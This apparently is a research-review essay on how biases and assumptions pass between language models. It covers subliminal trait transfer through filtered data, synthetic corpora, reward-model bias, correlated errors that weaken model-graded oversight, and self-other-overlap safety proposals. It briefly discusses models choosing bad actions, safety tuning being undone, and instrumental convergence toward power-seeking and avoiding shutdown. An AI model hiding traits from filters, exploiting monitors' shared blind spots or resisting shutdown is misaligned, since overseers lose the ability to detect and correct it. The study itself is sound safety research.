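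Other biases seem to begin in fine-tuning. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) examines how often a misleading cue, such as a user suggesting a wrong answer, makes a model abandon a correct one. The rate rose from 5.3% in a base model to 57.7% after the first stage of fine-tuning. For most such biases, the base model's activations gave little indication that the bias would develop. If the default towards separateness also comes from fine-tuning, as Ceresa and Ceresa suspect of individualism, developers could change it without training a new base model.

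### Reusing a frozen encoder

Engineers often build a chatbot that can see by connecting a ready-made vision network, the encoder, to a language model. They may freeze the encoder, so that its weights no longer change. If $f$ is the encoder and $g$ is everything after it, then for any two images

$$f(x_1) = f(x_2) \quad \Rightarrow \quad g(f(x_1)) = g(f(x_2)).$$

If $f$ discards the difference between two images, training $g$ cannot recover it. This is the strictest form of inheritance, but real encoders rarely give two different images exactly the same embedding.

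*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) tested chatbots on pairs of images with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2. It used 300 simple questions about 150 pairs, such as whether a dog is facing left or right. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. The chatbots got credit for a pair only if they answered both of its questions correctly, and most scored below the 25% expected from guessing. Two of them, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, use CLIP to encode images. Their scores on nine kinds of visual detail correlated with CLIP's at above 0.7, which suggests that they inherited its weaknesses, although nine data points are few.

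One of the nine kinds was the position of objects relative to each other. None of ten CLIP-type models matched more than a third of those image pairs to the right descriptions. The models share a weakness with spatial relations, but these have little to do with whether one thing depends on another. Adding DINOv2 as a second encoder improved the chatbot's answers about visual details, so the weakness was not permanent.

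More recent evidence suggests that when a model makes a visual error, its encoder has often captured the information needed for the correct answer. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, asked two models about the colour, material or shape of objects in photographs. They trained a simple classifier to detect whether each model's internal representation of the image supported the correct answer. They estimate that the information was present but unused in 84.4% of the errors by LLaVA-1.6 and 70.0% of those by Qwen2.5-VL, with lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%. Increasing the models' attention to the relevant object corrected these errors twice as often as errors where the classifier had not found the information. These questions are easier for an encoder than the ones in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, so both results can be right. But when two systems with the same encoder make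 the same mistake, the cause may be how they use its output.

### Distillation and subliminal learning

In distillation, developers train a student model to imitate a teacher model's output, usually because the student is cheaper to run. The student receives only that output. If a teacher's answers about scabies never mention the household, a student built on any base model can learn the same omission, but a person who reads the answers can also notice and correct it.

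Subliminal learning is harder to detect. Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for a certain animal, and had it generate unrelated data, such as lists of numbers. They filtered out any reference to the trait and fine-tuned a student model on the rest, but the student still acquired the trait.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated this with ten animals and then tried actors and politicians. Each student trained on 10,000 filtered sequences. After learning from a teacher with instructions to favour Donald Trump, Qwen2.5-7B named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a student of an ordinary teacher. A classifier could barely distinguish a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones (0.53, where 0.5 is guessing).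 But the effect was uneven. Qwen became *less* likely to name dogs, elephants and tigers after training on the matching numbers, and Ministral-8B showed almost no effect for any trait. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports transfer in eight further tasks, again unevenly: when the task was summarising, a preference for whales passed almost completely and one for giraffes not at all.

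In the experiments by Cloud and colleagues, the trait passed from teacher to student only if the two had the same base model or closely matched ones. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) confirms this for transfer between OLMo and Qwen, with three animals tested in each direction. The largest gain was for dogs, from 11.9% to 13.2%, and four of the six rates fell.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain this, and a simplified version is short. Let $\theta$ be the base's weights and $L$ the loss that the teacher's training reduces, so that the teacher takes a small step $\delta = -\eta \nabla L(\theta)$. On the number task, this step changes the network's outputs by about $J\delta$, where $J$ records how much each output changes with each weight. A student that starts from the same $\theta$ and takes a small step towards the teacher's outputs moves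 by $c\,J^\top J \delta$ for some positive $c$. The effect on the teacher's loss is

$$\nabla L(\theta)^\top \left(c\,J^\top J \delta\right) = -\frac{c}{\eta}\,\lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \le 0.$$

A square can't be negative, so a sufficiently small step never takes the student away from the trait, even though $L$ has nothing to do with numbers. A student with a different base has a different $J$, so the two $J$s no longer combine into a square and the guarantee no longer holds. The theorem also allows an effect of zero.

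Researchers disagree about how much of this would happen in ordinary training. Most of these experiments used LoRA, which saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small add-on. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights.

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, also used LoRA and tested whether a trait survives repeated distillation. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls, trained a fresh copy of the base model on the numbers each one produced, and repeated this for ten generations. The original teachers mentioned owls in every answer about animals. The first generation of students did so in 55.6% of answers and the tenth in 21.1%, while the untreated base model never did in 300 answers. The decay may be slower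 than usual because the team picked two of its three teachers for how much of their output passed the filter. In another line of models, the teacher answered mostly in words rather than numbers, little of its output passed the filter, and the trait disappeared.

So a default towards separateness could spread subliminally within a family of models, but there is little reason to expect it to spread between families unless the teacher model expresses it openly.

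### Training on model-written text

A developer who never distils a model on purpose may still train on other models' text, because so much of it is now on the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates from a sample of 5.1 million pages that about 24% of the pages a crawler could reach in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 in the two years before. This is a share of pages, so the share of words could be much lower. The share of pages was 27.5% on the least linked sites and 11.6% on the most linked, so a developer who favours well-known sites will collect less AI text.

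Many developers also add model-written text deliberately. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a corpus of 19.7 trillion tokens, of which 4.5 trillion were synthetic, with the synthetic share reaching 64% in later phases of training. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them made by rephrasing web text. *It's All Training* (2026) introduces an entirely synthetic corpus built from 50,000 Wikipedia articles. Developers share corpora too. The *Motif 3* (2026) report says that about 70% of that model's training data came from the Nemotron collections, so models that share no weights can still have learned from much the same text.

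When a model rephrases a text, it keeps most of the original but may leave something out. Suppose that each time a model rewrites a leaflet on scabies, it keeps the sentence about treating the household nine times in ten. After five successive rewrites, the sentence survives in $0.9^5$, or 59%, of copies. None of the copies contains a false statement, so a fact-checker would pass them all. Developers can prevent this loss by keeping the originals in the training data, or reverse it by generating text about the people the leaflets left out.

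### One model's judgements as another's reward

Developers often finish a chatbot's training with reinforcement learning, in which a reward model scores its answers and the chatbot learns to give answers that score well. The reward model is usually a fine-tuned language model itself, so the chatbot has a second line of ancestors. In the standard version of this method, which penalises the chatbot for moving too far from where it started, the ideal result for any two answers $a$ and $b$ is

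$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)} = \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\; e^{\beta\,(r(a) - r(b))}.$$

Here $\pi_0$ and $\pi$ are the chatbot's probabilities before and after training, $r$ is the reward, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the reward counts. If answers $a$ and $b$ start out equally likely and $a$ scores 2 points more with $\beta = 1$, then $a$ becomes about 7.4 times as likely as $b$. But an answer that the chatbot gave once in a million times would still be extremely rare after the same boost. Rewards work well for choosing among things a chatbot already does, but badly for teaching it to mention something it almost never considers, which is what correcting a blind spot would require.

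*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten reward models based on Llama or Gemma. Each model scored single-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while the Gemma-based models gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "friends". The underlying language models differed in the same way.

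They then trained reward models from both bases on identical human preferences. The gap narrowed early in training, but closing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. A gap between Qwen and the other two remained even after 100,000. A reward model can therefore pass on the values of its base model along with those of the people who supplied the comparisons.

This finding is unusually close to the subject of the critique because it involves freedom and friendship. It supports the idea that later systems inherit assumptions from earlier ones, but it counts against a uniform individualist default, since Llama and Gemma lean different ways. A reward model that scores "Freedom" above "Love" might also still score a medical answer correctly, such as one about scabies.

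### Passing on a representation without the behaviour

According to step 4 of the critique, later systems acquire the assumption, and "inherit" could be read to mean that they also act on it. Vo and colleagues found that a model can acquire a trait without acting on it. They had trained and tested their owl models with Qwen's usual system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation. When they left this prompt empty, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but on all twenty test questions its activations still differed from the base model's in the direction typical of owl-loving teachers. When they added the tenth generation's difference in activations to an untreated base model, that model mentioned owls in 18.9% of its answers, even with an empty system prompt.

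A network can still represent a feature that no longer affects its output. Suppose a detector outputs $\max(0,\, s + b)$, where $s$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't. With $b = 0$, the output matches $s$. If training changes $b$ to −2, the output is always 0, but $s$ still carries the information, and restoring $b$ to 0 makes the detector work again. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) studies small networks in which features share space and finds that restoring this one number is sometimes enough to recover a feature. In other cases training also weakens the internal signal, so an output of 0 doesn't by itself show whether the network has lost the feature.

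In large models, fine-tuning seems easier to reverse than to carry out. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) reports that training a model back towards an earlier stage was consistently easier than training it forwards, and that models fine-tuned for safety quickly returned towards their original behaviour when the researchers trained them the opposite way. If a developer taught a chatbot to consider the household, a customer's later fine-tuning on an unrelated task might therefore bring the old default back. No one appears to have tested this for separability.

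The owl experiments also differ from the critique because they involve a preference that a model has, rather than a blind spot, where something is missing. If a base model represents who depends on whom but rarely uses that information, a little fine-tuning might be enough to bring it out, as with the unused colours in the photographs. If the base model doesn't represent dependence at all, developers have to teach it from the beginning.

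### The loop through people

A model's assumptions can also reach later models through its users. People talk to a chatbot, adopt its way of framing a question, and use that framing in their own writing. Developers then train the next model on that writing. People can write all of this text themselves, so AI detectors wouldn't catch it.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model the loop as a problem of double counting. One AI model and $N-1$ users try to estimate the same quantity. Each user gives the AI's opinion a weight of $\lambda_2$ compared with their own, and the AI gives each user's opinion a weight of $\lambda_1$. The users don't realise that the AI's opinion is partly their own coming back to them. On each trip from the AI to the users and back, the recycled confidence is multiplied by

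$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1 \lambda_2.$$

When an AI and its users learn from each other, they can mistake their own repeated beliefs for new evidence. Suppose the AI gives each of its $N-1$ users a weight of $\lambda_1$, and each user gives the AI a weight of $\lambda_2$. If $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$ is above 1, this recycled confidence grows exponentially while real evidence accumulates only steadily, so the group becomes certain of whatever it believed early on. With 100 users and both weights at 0.2, the product is 4. But if the AI averages its users' beliefs, $\lambda_1$ is $1/(N-1)$ and the product is $\lambda_2$. The group then locks in its early beliefs only if people trust the AI more than themselves, which is a much stronger condition than giving it a weight of 0.2.

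Qiu and colleagues also looked for the loop in 837,989 real conversations with ChatGPT models. They measured the diversity of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages, and found that its trend turned downwards each of the three times the site switched to a newer version. When they followed individual heavy users, all six measures changed in the same direction, but only two of the results were statistically significant. Over the whole period, the diversity of these concepts rose among users of GPT-3.5. The researchers call their evidence preliminary, and users could discuss a narrower range of topics without adopting a model's view of them.

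The evidence is better for the step from text to model. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model that differed only in their training text about AI. They then asked each version to choose between a good and a bad action as an AI assistant. The ordinary version chose the bad action 45% of the time, compared with 31% for a version trained on almost no text about AI and 9% for one trained with an extra 1% of stories and articles about well-behaved AI. After identical fine-tuning, and with a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary version still chose the bad action 34% of the time, and the version with the extra text about well-behaved AI 9%. An extra 1% about *badly* behaved AI raised the rate to 51% at first, but after fine-tuning this version chose the bad action less often than the ordinary one, so later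 training can reverse the effect of the text.

These results make it plausible that assumptions about what an AI is could reinforce themselves. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a separate individual, with its own goals and a fear of being switched off, will talk to it as one. The chatbot adapts to the conversation and answers as such an individual would, which seems to confirm the assumption. If the transcript or the user's account of it ends up in training data, the next model may answer this way without any encouragement. The assumption of separability would then pass from people to models and back to people, with the model itself as its subject. However, a user who expects a chatbot to have no fixed self can also get answers that fit that expectation.

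Researchers have observed parts of this loop, but nobody appears to have traced an assumption about separateness through the whole of it. They could do so by randomly assigning people to chatbots that describe problems in terms of either individuals or relationships, collecting what those people later write on their own, and training two otherwise identical models on the two sets of writing. If the models then answered questions about an invented contagious disease differently, the assumption would have passed from the chatbots to the models through people who didn't intend to teach it.

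## Why models that share a blind spot are poor checks on one another

A patient who doubts a chatbot's advice about scabies can ask another company's chatbot. If both wrongly say to treat only the patient, the second answer seems to confirm the first. Developers rely on the same kind of check when they use language models to grade other models' answers or filter training text. A second model helps only if it tends to be right where the first is wrong, so it doesn't help with a blind spot they share.

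### Shared and scattered errors

Suppose three judges each get 10% of cases wrong, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

of cases, so voting cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. Now suppose that 5% of cases defeat all three judges at once and their other errors are independent. Each judge is still wrong 10% of the time overall, which means an error rate of $q = 0.05/0.95$, or about 5.3%, on the remaining cases. The majority is now wrong in

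$$0.05 + 0.95\left(3q^2(1-q) + q^3\right) \approx 0.058$$

of cases. No judge has become less accurate, but the vote fails twice as often. More judges would hardly help. A majority of nine independent judges would be wrong in fewer than one case in a thousand, whereas nine judges with the shared 5% would be wrong in 5.0% of cases, and no number of judges can get below 5%.

Agreement also becomes less informative. A unanimous verdict is wrong about once in 730 times when the three judges are independent, but about once in 17 with the shared errors. Someone who asks a human expert only about disputed cases would never ask about the shared 5%.

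Real panels can be worse than this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges with the same error rates would all be wrong on fewer than one. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than its best member (71.8%) and 22 points less than independent voting would have achieved. Kohli converts the average correlation $\bar\phi$ between the errors of $k$ judges into an effective number of independent votes:

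$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2.$$

For human annotators, the figure was 5.8. But people often disagreed about these items, and about half of the models' unanimous mistakes came from overusing the label "contradiction". Some of the correlation may therefore come from the models following a different convention for that label.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that 67 models all failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. Any method that picks one of the models' answers must fail on those problems too. The usual statistic, the average correlation between pairs of models, can't show how many problems all the models fail. Suppose two panels each have three judges, and every judge is wrong half the time. In the first panel, exactly two judges are wrong on three quarters of cases and none on the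 rest. In the second, all three are wrong on a quarter of cases and exactly one on the rest. The correlation between any two judges' errors is zero in both panels, but only the second panel has cases where all three judges are wrong.

A problem that every model gets wrong may simply be hard, and if their wrong answers differ, the disagreement is a warning. Voting can also work well when errors are scattered. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), accuracy on a mathematics contest rose from 41% with two models to 73% with six. But neither disagreement nor voting can reveal an error when the whole panel gives the same wrong answer.

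### Monoculture and its effects on people

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses "algorithmic monoculture" to mean many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a field of identical crops. The paper shows that monoculture can lower the overall quality of hiring even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than any one firm's own judgement. When two firms hire from the same ranking, the second firm takes the next name on the list. With its own ranking, it might notice a good candidate whom the algorithm had undervalued.

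In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) call it "outcome homogenisation" when the same individuals or groups get bad outcomes from every decision-maker. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, one good applicant in ten billion is rejected by all ten. If they all use the same algorithm, one in ten is, although the total number of wrongful rejections is the same.

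Using different models doesn't fully solve this. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, simulated a job market where each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms that each picked a language model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview. Random rankings would have left out 0.3%. Not all of this exclusion is a mistake, because firms with the same vacancy and perfect judgement would all reject the same 75%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on the total loss in one mathematical model of a hiring market and concludes that the risk there does not seem grave. But a modest total loss can still fall mostly on a few people.

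### How often models give the same wrong answer

Kim and colleagues also measured how often two models that both miss a question choose the same wrong option. Among 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. Among 349 models on questions that mostly had ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, and so did accurate models, even after the team controlled for company and architecture. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions both missed. The companies have announced no connection between the two models, but such close agreement suggests that both were built from the same earlier model.

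Random choice is too low a baseline, because exam writers choose wrong options that tempt people, and two students who have never met would often fall for the same ones. Mistakes in the answer key could also explain why better models seem to share more errors. Suppose 2% of the official answers are wrong, and good models give the correct answers to those questions. If two weak models miss the same 30% of the questions, errors in the key account for one in fifteen of their shared misses. If two strong models miss the same 4%, errors in the key account for half. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes a question whose official answer was B, but every model answered D.

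Faulty answer keys don't fully explain why models share errors. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 models made rough estimates of quantities, and their errors correlated at about 0.65 on the measures least sensitive to extreme values. An audit flagged 5.5% of the official answers as possibly wrong, but removing them changed the models' average shared error by only about 5%.

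Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for the fact that accurate models often agree just because both are right. Their measure, CAPA, compares the agreement they observe with the agreement they would expect from independent models of the same accuracy:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

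If two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, their expected agreement by chance is $0.8^2 + 0.2^2/3$, or about 65%. If they actually agree on 75% of the questions, CAPA is 0.28. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with models in its band from other developers. CAPA rose with accuracy, and question difficulty explained little of the rise.

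They also found that models acting as judges favoured models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after controlling for accuracy. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen model had scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41%, compared with 51% for the Llama model).

A high correlation between models' errors can overstate how much they share a blind spot. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models on 568 yes-or-no forecasts correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. A forecaster's error is the stated probability minus the outcome, so all forecasters err in the same direction when something surprising happens. Two people who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any false belief.

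An error that many models share is not always shared by all of them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Choosing models for their differences helps a little. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) estimated how much structure two models' replies share by measuring how well the replies compress together. They used 38 models' replies to open-ended prompts and controlled for reply length, meaning and the models' ability. Pairs whose replies shared less structure also shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks (average correlation −0.22). Five-model panels chosen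 for this diversity gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable panels.

### Similar answers to open questions

Models also give similar answers to questions that have no single correct answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied more than 70 models and gave 25 of them 100 open-ended prompts, collecting 50 replies to each prompt from each model. The average similarity between different models' replies ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly compared it to a river.

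*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) points out that any two replies to the same prompt share a topic and a format. Even replies that expressed different ideas typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Pairs in the original data exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so some of the effect remained. The river also appeared in 80.5% of the 750 time metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from newer models. But neither team compared the models with people, who also say that time flows. Such a habit makes writing duller but doesn't make any model miss a fact, so it is weak evidence for a shared blind spot.

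### Representations, data or post-training

According to the five-step critique, shared representations cause shared errors. Kim and colleagues mention the translation of embeddings between models as a possible explanation, but don't test it. Goel and colleagues ask whether the convergence that Huh and colleagues described leads to similar mistakes. They note that finding out what similarity causes would require making models less alike without making them worse, which is an open problem.

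Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, come closest to testing the role of representations. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read from a model's activations whether it treats a claim as true. Across 15 models from five families, the probes' errors correlated at 0.28, compared with 0.25 for the errors in the models' own answers. The correlation barely changed when the two probes in each pair had separate training examples. So at least some of the shared errors are already present in the models' internal states before the models put them into words. But two models that learned the same false claim from the same text could both represent it as true even if the rest of their representations differed.

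The team also shows why choosing a checker from another family may do little. If two readers accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, both accept the same false claim at the rate

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two probes each err 20% of the time, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts the rate at which both err from 9.8% to 8.2%. For one type of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them, and the measured rates of shared error were 9.8% and 8.9%. For another type, the rate of shared error was slightly higher across families than within them.

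Training data has better experimental support as a cause. Bommasani and colleagues found that sharing training data reliably made outcomes more homogeneous, while the results for sharing a base model were mixed. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) infers a similar cause from four rival companies' models, whose answers about the world's writing systems departed from scholarly data in nearly the same way (an average correlation of 0.94). This pattern is closer to the cultural default that critics have in mind than a shared mistake in mathematics would be. But the study didn't vary the training text, so it can't rule out similar post-training (the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant) as the cause.

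Two studies of post-training seem to conflict. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) compares a base model with its assistant version by sampling ten answers from each to 200 questions. All ten were similar for 1.0% of questions with the base model and 28.5% with the assistant. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, found that fine-tuning could reveal and amplify similarity among answers but not introduce it, and that prompting alone could narrow base models' answers in the same way. Both can be right if a base model already favours one answer but gives it consistently only when it responds as an assistant would. Neither result is about errors, since a model can repeat a correct answer.

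No study has separated these causes. Researchers could do so by training small models from scratch, independently varying how much text, post-training data and architecture they share, and checking whether representational similarity still predicts shared wrong answers among pairs with the same amount in common. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) reports a statistical version of this test for games between models, in which similarity predicted how models played together in two games but not in a third, after controlling for differences in their choices. Similarity might predict shared errors no better, because models with similar early layers can reason differently.

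### Errors that nobody marks as errors

All these studies of shared errors need a reference, usually an answer key or human judgement. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified where students were going wrong in 100 samples of mathematics tutoring. On a chance-corrected scale, the models' agreement with one another was 0.76 to 0.78, but their agreement with the human consensus was only 0.52 to 0.60. The human labels made it possible to detect a reading that the models shared. If the human experts had shared that reading too, the models would have scored well even if it was wrong.

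Separability may be an assumption of this kind. Suppose the people who write a medical benchmark think only about the patient. For a question about a contagious rash, they would give full marks to a model that recommends only treating the patient. A rater with the same assumption may even mark down an answer that mentions the household, because it seems off topic. Developers who reward models for pleasing such raters would train the models to leave out this useful information.

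More judges can't solve this. Let $t$ be the true quality of an answer, $b$ a bias that judges and reference share, and $e$ and $u$ their separate errors:

$$\text{judge's score} = t + b + e, \qquad \text{reference score} = t + b + u.$$

The scores depend on $t$ and $b$ only through their sum, so we can't tell from them how much of that sum is bias. Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation*, proves for a model of this type that such a bias is "silently credited as quality". Averaging over more judges removes $e$ but not $b$, so people become more confident in a score that is still biased.

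Researchers can find some errors without an answer key by looking for contradictions. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models both accept both claims, they share an error. If both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent, and the team proves that the answers alone can't distinguish this case from one where both models are right. On three of the datasets, the check caught only 5–39% of the false claims that pairs of probes both accepted. An assumption about separateness would probably produce consistent errors too. For example, a model that overlooks the household would accept "treating the patient is enough" and reject "the family needs treatment too".

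This makes the critique hard to test, but it doesn't support it. A critic who treats agreement between models, raters and benchmarks as a sign of how deep the assumption goes makes the claim impossible to refute. The critique can instead be tested against outcomes that don't depend on anyone's judgement, such as whether the mites came back or who fell ill in a simulated epidemic. Such tests are possible wherever assuming separability leads to false predictions, and it creates a blind spot only in those cases.

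An easier first test could use the leaderboard data from Kim and colleagues. Researchers could mark the questions that require understanding how one thing depends on another, then check whether models share more wrong answers on those than on other equally hard questions. Nobody appears to have sorted the shared errors this way. The test would miss any mistakes that the question writers also made, but a clear difference would be the first direct evidence for step 5.

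### One correction for many models

Similarity between models also has a benefit, because what researchers learn about one model may hold for others. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) demonstrates this with steering vectors, directions that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to change its behaviour. Each language model has an output vector for every token. Let $u_i$ be the vector for token $i$ in a small model and $u'_i$ the vector for the same token in a larger one. The researchers fit the linear map $A$ that best carries one set to the other, then apply it to the small model's steering vector $v$:

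$$A = \arg\min_{M} \sum_i \lVert M u_i - u'_i \rVert^2, \qquad v' = A v.$$

They used this to map vectors for toxic language from Llama 3 models with one and three billion parameters to one with eight billion. In most cases, subtracting the mapped vector had much the same effect as subtracting the larger model's own vector. These models belong to one family, so this is a favourable case for transfer. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) also reports transfer between language models, with better results on some tasks than on others.

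*SharedSAE* (2026) builds one dictionary of features for several language models. If researchers found an entry for "this person depends on that one", they could look for it in every model the dictionary covers. They would have to check that the entry wasn't an accident of how they built the dictionary, because *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that dictionaries can work equally well without containing the same features.

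This would help only if at least one model already represents who depends on whom. Researchers could then look for a direction that makes that model use the information, and transfer that direction to the other models.

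## Attempts to weaken the separation of self and other in AI models

Some researchers have tried to change how a model represents itself in relation to people. They worry more about conflict than about missed facts, and suspect that an AI with a strong sense of being separate is more likely to become people's rival and that weakening this sense would make it safer. Laukkonen and colleagues take the idea from Buddhist accounts of non-duality, while *How a Non-Dual Language Could Redefine AI Safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes the sense of separateness to the way developers train AI and the structure of human language.

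### From separateness to rivalry

Put together, their argument has four steps:

1. AI systems represent themselves as separate from people and the rest of the world.
2. A system that does so puts its own goals and survival above everyone else's.
3. It therefore treats people as obstacles or resources.
4. A system with a weaker sense of separateness would have less reason to do this.

The post cites reinforcement learning's division of the world into an agent and an environment as evidence that AI systems represent themselves as separate, but this division only marks which variables the system controls. The post also argues that sentences with a subject, a verb and an object teach models to represent actors as separate from the world they act on. But "The baby needs its mother" has the same structure and describes dependence. Better evidence is that chatbots routinely distinguish themselves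 from their users, at least in what they write.

The step from separateness to selfishness has the least support. Suppose an AI maximises

$$r = u_{\text{self}} + w\,u_{\text{others}},$$

where the two $u$ terms measure how well things go for the AI and for everyone else. With $w = 0$ it is indifferent to others, with $w = 1$ it counts their welfare as much as its own, and with $w = -1$ it wants to harm them. The boundary between the AI and everyone else is in the same place each time. Actual models also differ in how selfishly they behave. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, found "excessive cooperation" by GPT-4o in economic games, while the reasoning model o3-mini played more consistently for its own payoff. Nobody has shown that o3-mini has a stronger sense of being separate.

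The post claims that such a system would treat people as obstacles or resources. It bases this on instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to seek power and resources. This is a serious argument, but it doesn't require the AI to have a sense of self. A machine with the goal of mining gold will mine more if nobody switches it off, whether or not it regards itself as separate from the mine.

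The evidence that a weaker boundary would help comes mostly from humans. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) cites brain studies in which extreme altruists responded more similarly to their own and other people's distress, while people with psychopathic traits showed less of this overlap in response to pain. These are correlations, and caring about others could produce the overlap. Laukkonen and colleagues acknowledge that there is little direct evidence that non-dual insight makes people kinder, and that people can misuse such insights. They also think non-duality may not be enough to give an AI good motives, so they add a separate principle of "boundless care". If care has to be added separately, it's unclear how much removing the boundary contributes.

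### Lowering confidence in the boundary

Laukkonen and colleagues express their proposal in terms of active inference, a theory from neuroscience. In this theory, an agent continually guesses at the hidden causes of what it senses, and it adjusts its guesses and actions to reduce a quantity called free energy. Free energy is low when the guesses explain the observations well without departing far from what the agent expected. For a non-dual agent, their formula amounts to

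$$F = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\ln q(s,e) - \ln p(o \mid s,e,\gamma_e) - \ln p(s \mid e) - \ln p(e)\big].$$

Here $s$ stands for the agent's own states, $e$ for those of the environment, and $o$ for the observations. The agent's current joint guess about $s$ and $e$ is $q(s,e)$, and $\mathbb{E}_q$ is the average over that guess. The terms with $p$ are the agent's model of how likely different states are and what it would observe in each. The precision $\gamma_e$ sets how confident the agent is in the environment's contribution to what it senses. Laukkonen and colleagues say that guessing $s$ and $e$ jointly makes the boundary between self and other less rigid.

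The formula allows this but doesn't bring it about. For any two variables, $p(s \mid e)\,p(e)$ equals $p(s,e)$, even if they have nothing to do with each other. An agent that believed itself completely independent of the world could use the same formula. Nor does any symbol stand for the boundary. As a simplified illustration of what $\gamma_e$ does, suppose a robot pushes a cart. Its motor commands suggest that the cart moved 10 cm, and its view of the floor suggests 14 cm. If it gives the commands a weight of 1 and the outside evidence a weight of $\gamma_e$, its estimate is

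$$\frac{10 + 14\gamma_e}{1 + \gamma_e},$$

which is 12 cm for $\gamma_e = 1$ and 13 cm for $\gamma_e = 3$. Changing $\gamma_e$ changes how much the robot relies on outside evidence, but not whether it considers itself separate from the cart.

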